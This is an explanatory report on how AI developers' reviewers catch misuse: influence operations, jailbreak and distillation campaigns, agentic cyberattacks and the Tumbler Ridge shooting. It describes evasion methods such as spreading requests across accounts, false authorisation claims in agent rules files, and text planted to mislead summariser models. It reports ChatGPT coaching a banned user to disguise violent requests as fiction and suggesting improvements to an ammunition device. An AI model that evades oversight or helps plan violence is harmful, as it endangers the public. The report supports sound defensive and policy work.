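A reviewer would have had much more trouble recognising a LinkedIn post promoting the Burke Institute or an English article about Iran as part of an influence operation. The article might have expressed an honest opinion, and many honest writers ask for help with their English. The account's history would have helped in the Iranian case because it showed the user writing to editors under seven names, which few people do. It would have helped less with an employee of a Russian broadcaster who asked for headlines and captions, because writing them is ordinary newsroom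 work.

The revealing conversation also has to reach the reviewers' queue. Software may well flag a request to smear a politician, but a polite request in Russian to tidy up a monthly report contains no obvious threat. Internal detections led to two of Anthropic's nine cases. Five came from investigations, and Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to most of those accounts. A flag could have started some of those investigations, so triage reviewers may have contributed to them.

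A triage reviewer could therefore have justified a ban in perhaps half of the cases described here, if they had seen the right conversation. But they could not have traced the 70 websites to a French agency or discovered that the Burke Institute's articles were copies, because that took searches outside the chat, often with help from other companies. For an influence operation, this extra work matters more than the ban, because the fake accounts and websites stay online until someone else removes them.

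### Mistaking political speech for an operation

Both companies define an influence operation by its deception, regardless of which side the operator supports, and anyone may ask a chatbot for an argument against arming Ukraine. But a reviewer sees the opinion first, and after dozens of Russian cases may start to treat criticism of Ukraine alone as a sign of an influence operation, although plenty of people with no connection to Russia criticise it too.

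Operations often borrow opinions that already exist. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the US. The influencer's real followers might have written similar messages. A reviewer who learned to recognise operators by what they said would be most likely to suspect the people the operators were imitating.

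In an invented example, 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot for a large batch of political posts, and 100 of them are running influence operations. Of those 100, 80 ask for the posts to sound like unconnected members of the public. So do 1% of the others, perhaps for a novel or a training exercise. A reviewer who banned everyone who made that request would catch 80 operators and about 1,000 innocent people. Checking whether the posts had appeared online under different names would clear most of the innocent people, but a reviewer with five minutes per case cannot do that every time.

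The Kenyan case is borderline. One person wrote tweets praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. A party volunteer could do much of this openly by drafting 50 messages for supporters to post in their own names. Anthropic objected because this person told Claude to make a coordinated campaign look spontaneous, and fake accounts then spread the tweets. Without that instruction, a reviewer would have had little reason to ban the account.

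Hiding one's identity is not enough either. An Iranian dissident may need a false name and a VPN to stay out of prison. The exile network had a similar reason for secrecy, but it also impersonated a real man and deceived his friends. Those acts would justify a ban whichever side of Iranian politics the network supported.

State media are harder to classify. RT and Sputnik are openly Russian, so an employee who uses Claude to write a caption for RT is not necessarily deceiving anyone. Anthropic has a stronger case against the contractor who also supplied content to a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent. Anthropic grouped both kinds of work under one heading. A reviewer who did the same with another government's broadcaster could ban ordinary journalists.

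The developer may also have a stake in the debate that an operation targets. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned in June. One of the debates they targeted was about data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business, so it has an interest in the outcome. The evidence of fake personas can still justify the bans. Outside researchers would be better placed to judge such cases if they could examine the evidence, including evidence from cases in which OpenAI investigated a critic and found a real person.

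Reviewers often have time to investigate before they ban someone for political content. Most of the campaigns described here had tiny audiences, so another week of checking would have done little harm, while a mistaken ban could silence someone just before an election. Reviewers have less time if the operator is harassing a dissident or talking to someone under a stolen name.

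## Whether reviewers can catch sustained attempts to get past safeguards

Most of the influence operators could get what they wanted from a chatbot by asking for it, but someone who wants working malware is often refused at first and has to find a way around the refusal. Plenty of people try to get around refusals out of curiosity. A student who sees a jailbreak online may paste it into ChatGPT to find out whether it still works, try two more versions and lose interest. A reviewer can usually dismiss that case or send a warning.

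In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an AI company's sustained campaign to extract Claude's reasoning. The company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the company then built a much larger operation on the few techniques that worked.

Reviewers can recognise such a campaign only if they can see that the requests are connected. If the company had spread its 12,000 requests over 1,200 accounts, each account would have sent ten, about as many as a casual user might try in an evening.

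### What the attempts leave behind

Failed attempts produce bursts of refusals. They may also produce near-identical prompts from supposedly unrelated accounts, which may share a payment card or a server, or be active at the same hours.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A software company may send the same few hundred prompts every night to check that its product still works. A security researcher who plans to report a flaw will collect many refusals while looking for it. Thousands of students may share one university's network. An investigator needs several signs together, as in the weapons cases.

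If a jailbreak deceives both the model and the classifiers, the model answers and nothing raises a flag. Software that counts refusals can't distinguish an attacker who has found a working jailbreak from a user who has given up and gone back to ordinary questions, because the refusals stop in both cases. Reviewers therefore have their best chance of catching an attacker while the attempts are still failing, and they lose that chance if the attacker got a working jailbreak from someone else.

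### What automated agents change

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results with little supervision. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code as an agent to steal data and demand ransoms, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000. The operation may have affected 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

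The criminal kept standing instructions for Claude Code in a file. The file began with a claim that the user tested clients' networks under official support contracts, then described attack methods and preferred targets. A reviewer who read only the opening might have believed the claim, because companies do pay people to attack their networks. The ransom notes that Claude later wrote clearly showed that the claim was false.

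Unlike in the biology cases, an investigator here can ask the network's owner whether they ordered a security test, though a triage reviewer with only five minutes cannot.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group behind it, which Anthropic suspects of working for a state, connected Claude Code to freely available hacking tools. Claude then ran the commands itself, moved from one stage of the attack to the next and decided what data to collect. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

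The group's individual methods were unremarkable. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, counted 30 of them, and dozens of less dangerous users had each tried about as many. The danger came from how the agent linked the steps together, so a reviewer with a list of the requests would have had little reason to rank the group above those users.

The Russian espionage group in the September 2026 report used AI agents to rebuild its malware each time security software detected it. According to Anthropic, the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions, so a reviewer would have had few messages from which to judge that person's intentions. The pattern of rebuilding was itself suspicious, though, because legitimate programmers rarely keep rebuilding their software to evade antivirus products.

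Agents also weaken the argument that a late review is often soon enough, because that argument assumes harmful projects take weeks. In one intrusion, criminals used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened the flag the next morning could have banned the account and warned the victim, but the data might already have been taken. For its most capable models, Anthropic has therefore added software that blocks requests for things like ransomware and mass data theft as they arrive.

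### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru and colleagues also ran Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse over a year. They identified the attack methods in the summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

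The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Two-thirds of all the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement (getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network), but their scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Some signs that investigators usually rely on were only weakly related to an account's score. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. If a developer ranked its review queue by how many different suspicious things each user had asked for, reviewers would often open the wrong accounts first.

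The study has several limits:

- Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a representative sample even of the accounts that Anthropic banned.
- Better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, as they acknowledge.
- Part of the link between lateral movement and high scores is probably built in, because a user who is already moving through a victim's network is likely to score highly for harm.
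- The published results do not separate the accounts that software found from those that investigators found. They therefore cannot show how many of these users a person caught, and they say nothing about users whom nobody caught.

### Reading summaries instead of sessions

No review team could read all the traffic from the largest campaigns. One campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At one minute per exchange, reading that day's traffic would take about 50,000 hours, which would require more than 7,000 people each working a seven-hour day.

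Investigators can instead read software-generated summaries and open the original text where something looks wrong. This makes the job possible, but an accurate summary can still leave out what matters. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. The studio told customers that everyone on the apps was human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and a summary would probably have described it that way. Only someone who knew how the studio advertised the apps could have recognized the fraud.

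A summary may also repeat the user's account of the work. In the chikungunya case, Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to another company's model. The platform's developer described this to Claude as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A summary that repeated that description would have made the work look like routine engineering.

A model that condenses thousands of messages into a summary can leave out one decisive sentence. An attacker could also plant text in a session to mislead the model that summarises it. Criminals have already obtained an AI vendor's access keys by planting instructions that targeted its automated testing system. Investigators could reduce these risks by reading a random sample of the original exchanges alongside each summary. The 832-account study has the same weakness, since its results omit any technique missing from an account's summary.

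### What happens after a ban

A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention. Influence operators return too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that came back to ChatGPT and wrote video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

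Reseller relays, like the one that served the poxvirus researcher, make it easier for banned users to return. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. The network also mixed suspicious traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make detection harder.

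Other attackers use stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. According to the September report, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The targets included European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations. The campaign's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

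In such cases a ban may fall on the victim. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Pro account and company organization both banned for "Distillation"*, someone from a travel company writes that OpenAI closed the company's accounts after a stranger used the company's key, and that no human had replied in a week. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, the company's billing record would have helped a reviewer, because the writer describes one sharp burst of charges against months of low, steady use.

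Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of relay accounts so it can ban them together. It can also ask users it suspects to prove their identity, and ban those who fail. This makes each new account harder to open, but it will not stop everyone. One criminal group in the September report had used automation to pass identity checks at other companies.

### How patterns of use exposed model copying

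Some of the largest campaigns contained no dangerous requests. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid others from copying their models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

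Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent Claude variations of the same kind of prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A triage reviewer would have dismissed almost any of these exchanges if it were seen alone.

Anthropic then used other records to identify the companies. Accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers there. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

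By September the campaigns were much larger. The figures below come from Anthropic, and the periods differ.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent or relay accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
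| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

A mass ban can achieve little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. But some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which gave Anthropic evidence that the companies used the same relays.

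Other developers report similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a coordinated attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary use rather than breaking into OpenAI's systems. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. In September, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of such copying in an advisory covered by Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory supports the developers' claims, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' evidence.

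Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI uses both machine learning and human review to find users who score its models' answers, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of training data.

Reviewers can find almost no sign of copying when a company buys transcripts of other people's conversations. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. Middlemen such as third-party apps had recorded real users' exchanges with Claude and sold them. The users wanted the answers for their own purposes, so their exchanges would not have looked like a copying campaign.

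Honest customers can appear to be copying a model. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an anonymous post whose author says that Anthropic accused their company of distillation and gave it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The author suspected that the company's automated tests, which run every time it changes its AI settings, had prompted the accusation. Cornelißen notes that nothing in the post has been proved, but the explanation is plausible because such tests send many similar prompts at regular times. If the customer could reach a human reviewer before the deadline, the reviewer could settle the question by asking to see the test program.

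### What an investigation adds to a ban

By October, new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The company calls this early evidence, and it can measure only the copying that it detects. The methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so they work on accounts that no reviewer has examined.

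The classifiers also affect honest users. Their false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may still have to pay for it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

Investigations help developers decide what to fix, and a fix can work against everyone who uses the same trick, whereas a ban stops one user for a while. After the extortion case in 2025, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity and a second detection method for its ordinary enforcement system. The 832-account study led it to extend its classifiers and probes to the behaviour of the highest-risk users. Anthropic also noticed that copiers often edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and with Claude Fable 5.1 it stopped new API accounts from making such edits.

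A fix at one company can also send attackers to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. At that point, warning the other developer mattered more than another ban by Anthropic.

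Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as server addresses, with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. The biggest American developers are also cooperating against model copying, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Server addresses stop being useful when attackers switch servers, and a US government advisory describes copiers who switch routes automatically after a block, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Descriptions of how a group works should stay useful longer. But if one company wrongly accuses a customer and shares the accusation, other companies could cut that customer off too.

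### Finding jailbreaks before attackers do

Developers can also look for jailbreaks themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an AI chip. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI added protections.

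The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' results. Real attackers can't, so they would probably need longer.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. In Anthropic's 2025 research on constitutional classifiers, participants in such a programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early system. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the forbidden questions. Bounty hunters explain what they did, so the developer doesn't have to reconstruct it from logs. But someone who can earn more by using a jailbreak has little reason to report it, and a reward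 does not guarantee good behaviour. One hacker in the September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

Red-teaming and bounties are better than review for finding jailbreaks. They can be used before a model's release, before any user is harmed, and they do not require anyone to read private conversations. Review is more useful for learning how real attackers operate. Testing Claude's refusals would not have revealed a relay with 20,000 accounts or a hacktivist using other people's keys.

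Red teaming can also help reviewers find attackers who have already succeeded. When a red team finds a jailbreak that raises no flag, the developer can look for the same method in any conversations it has kept and send matches to an investigator.

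## Threats of violence and the decision to tell the police

A developer can block a jailbreak by changing its software, but that does little to stop a user who intends to shoot people, because the user can go ahead without a chatbot. If a reviewer thinks such a user is serious, the company has to decide whether to tell someone who can intervene, usually the police.

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. It closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people.

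### From the first flag to the shooting

The public learned of the ban ten days after the attack, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it because, O'Leary writes, the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

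The Wall Street Journal had already reported a disagreement among the staff, which O'Leary does not mention. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* summarizes the Journal's report that Van Rootselaar had described several scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees thought she intended to commit real violence. Several reviewers pressed OpenAI's leaders to act, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

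Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

Most of what is known about the second account comes from Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* magazine, who read large parts of her chats. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his findings. She told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained why OpenAI had flagged her and advised her to present violent requests as fictional or hypothetical. She got past some refusals that way and others by repeating herself. On the day of the attack, she asked when during the school day shootings tend to happen.

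Follman also reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer and later suggested improvements, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The shooter killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 other people were injured.

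Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

### Who decided not to call the police

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. People who had been at the school filed 30 more suits in September, and the province sued that autumn.

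According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the September suits newly allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, allegedly overruled them. One complaint blames the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and alleges that Altman approved the decision. British Columbia also claims that leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

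The complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He says the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no role.

In the statement as Bond quotes it, Kwon does not say who made the decision or deny that investigators recommended a referral. The Journal's reporting supports the claim that some staff wanted to call the police, but there is much weaker support for the claim that Lehane overruled them.

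| | OpenAI's position | The plaintiffs' position |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in June 2025 | They broke the rules but did not show credible and imminent planning | They showed a credible threat of gun violence |
| Decision not to refer | Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part | Executives overruled the safety team to protect the company's image |
| Second account | OpenAI did not know about it until after the shooting | OpenAI failed to stop her from returning |
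| ChatGPT's answers | It refused often and recommended help | It encouraged her and helped her plan |
| Legal responsibility | OpenAI had no duty to warn the police | OpenAI was negligent and aided the attack |

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It filed the request weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). OpenAI also argues that any legal action belongs in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

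In the filing, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI also says she disliked the more cautious answers she received after updates in autumn 2025 and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

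These numbers are a stronger defense for OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her than against the claim that the company should have warned someone, because a user who receives 1,800 refusals has kept asking for something the model should not provide. It is unclear how many refusals came from each account, or whether any on the second account raised a flag.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge the conversations for themselves. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal them entirely. She ordered the plaintiffs to publish court papers that quote the chats, with narrow redactions for material such as weapons instructions. A decision on the complete logs is still pending.

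### Whether detection worked and the decision failed

The common view that OpenAI detected the threat in June 2025 but made the wrong decision about it is mostly right. Software flagged one account among hundreds of millions of users, and the people who reviewed the account thought it was serious enough to close, so better software would not have changed what OpenAI did next.

The decision may have failed because the criteria were too strict, because staff misapplied good criteria, or because a manager overruled staff who applied them correctly. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current rules, which suggests that the old criteria were at least part of the problem. If the plaintiffs are right about the executives, looser criteria alone won't fix the problem, because an executive could still overrule the staff who apply them.

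OpenAI banned a user over violence but did not recognise the same person returning with a second account. Follman has asked whether the company's software ever flagged that account and says the company has not answered. Disguising requests as fiction may have kept the software from flagging it. If the software did flag it, a reviewer may have seen the new account without knowing about the old one.

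Hindsight may also make the first account look more clearly dangerous than it did at the time. A fair test would compare her conversations with those of everyone else OpenAI banned over violence that month. If hers stood out, the reviewers who wanted to call the police were right on the evidence they had. If hundreds of others wrote much the same and hurt nobody, a rule that required reporting her would also have sent the police to hundreds of harmless people. O'Leary's letter does not include that comparison.

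A referral might not have prevented the attack either. Canadian police can seek a warrant to take guns from someone who has committed no crime, so they would have had more options than OpenAI. But the police would have had to recognise the danger and keep watching for eight months.

Police do not always act on good warnings. In January 2018, a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the warning to its Miami office, and Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, 40 days after the call.

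### How professionals judge a threat

Threat assessors try to work out whether a particular person is moving towards violence. They work for police forces, schools and large employers, often in teams that include a mental health specialist. They distinguish between making a threat and posing one, because many people who threaten violence never attack, and many attackers never threaten their victims.

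Vossekuil and colleagues (2002), in *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*, studied 37 attacks at American schools. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their target beforehand, but in 81% of the attacks at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning it. An assessor would therefore have missed most of these attackers by waiting for a direct threat, but could often have learned something by talking to their friends.

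To judge a threat's credibility, an assessor asks whether the person has a motive, could get a weapon and has a workable plan. Preparation counts for more than angry language, so someone who has bought ammunition or visited the intended site is more worrying than someone who has only described an attack.

Signs that violence is imminent include a chosen date, a farewell message or a recent loss that seems to leave the person no alternative. *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (Meloy et al., 2012) also lists a sudden burst of activity related to the target. Other warning behaviours on its list, such as fixation on a person or cause, or identification with earlier attackers, can appear long before an attack.

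Assessors rarely decide from one document. They can interview the person, ask relatives what has changed and check for a gun licence, then return a few weeks later. A reviewer at OpenAI has much less information.

| What the assessor wants to know | Where an assessor can look | What a chatbot transcript may show |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a motive? | Interviews, school or work records | A long account in the user's words, possibly fictional |
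| Can the person get a weapon? | Licences, relatives, police records | Only what the user mentions or uploads |
| Has preparation begun? | Purchases, witnesses, a search of the home | Questions about weapons, places or past attacks |
| Is the behaviour changing? | Family, friends, teachers | Changes over time, if the user keeps one account |
| Is anything holding the person back? | Relatives, doctors, the person concerned | Very little unless the user brings it up |

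A transcript can also contain things the person has told nobody else. A teenager who threatens a school in front of classmates may want to frighten or impress them. A user alone with ChatGPT has no audience, which can make the same words more worrying. But the user may be writing a novel, or may be distressed by violent thoughts and confiding in the chatbot because they don't want to act on them.

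Follman reports that Van Rootselaar's two chatbot accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and discussions of guns and explosives. An assessor would take that combination seriously, but the reviewers in June 2025 could see only the first account.

### Why OpenAI loosened its criteria

Specific details have long been a sign of a serious threat. O'Toole's FBI guide *The School Shooter* (2000) describes a high-level threat as direct, specific and plausible, with signs that the person has taken concrete steps toward carrying it out. A message that names a school, a gun and a date would qualify.

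These details work less well as a minimum requirement. People ask a chatbot about what they don't know, so a user who already owns a gun and has chosen a school may have no reason to mention either. A user who is months from acting may not have chosen a date. OpenAI's current criteria therefore allow a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing. O'Leary does not describe the earlier criteria, but her explanation suggests they relied more on those details.

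OpenAI still describes its threshold for referral as an "imminent and credible" risk, but says it would now refer the first account to the police, which it banned eight months before the shooting. That is hard to reconcile with "imminent" unless the word now covers a danger that could become urgent at some unknown time.

Canadian law has used the word in a similar way. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who had told a psychiatrist hired for his defence that he planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court allowed the psychiatrist to break confidentiality. It required the danger to be serious enough to create a sense of urgency, but accepted that the violence might happen some time in the future.

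O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so the work probably started before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force by then, staff could have used them to check accounts banned under the old ones. In the letter, she promises better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the software's thresholds and a direct contact for Canadian police, but not a review of old bans.

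Looser criteria leave more to the reviewer's judgement. OpenAI sends potentially serious cases for deeper investigation, where staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. These criteria can make reviewers more consistent, but reviewers may still lack facts they need about a user's life.

OpenAI has also added milder responses than calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's have received an alert when OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence.

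### What more than 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. In the first half of the year, it filed an average of about 63,000 reports of child abuse material per quarter. Referrals over violence are still rare, as one would expect if each follows a detailed investigation.

OpenAI says its law enforcement referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company disclosed little to support this claim. It did not give the number of conversations or users behind the referrals, the countries or agencies that received them, the number of arrests or charges, the number of referrals that turned out to be mistaken, or a figure for any earlier quarter.

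Without these figures, the total could reflect very different kinds of performance. OpenAI might have investigated 250 cases thoroughly and referred most of them, or examined 20,000 and referred one in 100. The police might have prevented 50 attacks or visited 200 people who posed no danger. If next quarter's total doubles, the cause could be an increase in violent users, better detection or looser criteria.

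OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence of success. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

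The case shows that a referral can lead to an arrest in another country, but not that OpenAI prevented a murder. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether the chatbot had invited him to continue a fictional story or had taken him seriously and urged him to get help.

Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The referral is therefore not one of the 200, although OpenAI cited the case to support that number. The other story concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Rijo does not report a conviction in either case.

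OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but hasn't committed to particular measures. The most useful would be the number of cases at each stage, from flag to investigation to referral, and what the police found. OpenAI may not know what the police found, because police forces have no general obligation to tell the person who reported a threat how the case ended.

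### The duty to warn that courts gave psychotherapists

The best-known American case on warning potential victims began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he planned to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

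In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another step. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* had told the police, but the patient still killed the victim.

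The ruling was an exception, because American law does not usually require a person to protect a potential victim from someone else unless the person has a special relationship with one of them. In LMU Newsroom's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*, law professor Colin Doyle says the legal system generally "disfavors" holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions.

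OpenAI argues that it does not have a therapist's relationship with its users. A therapist examines a patient, is professionally trained to judge their condition and sees them repeatedly. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI's staff never meet them. A court that treated them all as patients would give OpenAI a far larger duty than any therapist has.

The comparison works better for the few users whose conversations a trained reviewer has read. By then, the company knows about the threat and has considered whether to call the police. Some people also confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says that a chatbot can take part in the planning, unlike a search engine that someone uses to find a gun shop.

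Even if the court accepted the comparison, the plaintiffs might lose. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy. The same California court found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar named no person or school in June 2025, a Californian therapist who heard the same words might not have had to warn anyone either.

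In another lawsuit, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman known as Jane Doe says she reported a ChatGPT user who was stalking her. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict him. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is true, OpenAI knew who was in danger and could have asked her for context that a transcript lacks.

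A duty that depends on what a company's staff have read could also discourage companies from reviewing conversations. OpenAI's risk of being sued would be greatest when it employed people to read alarming conversations, and a competitor could reduce its own risk by employing none. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every large developer to look for threats, but that would mandate the monitoring that privacy advocates oppose.

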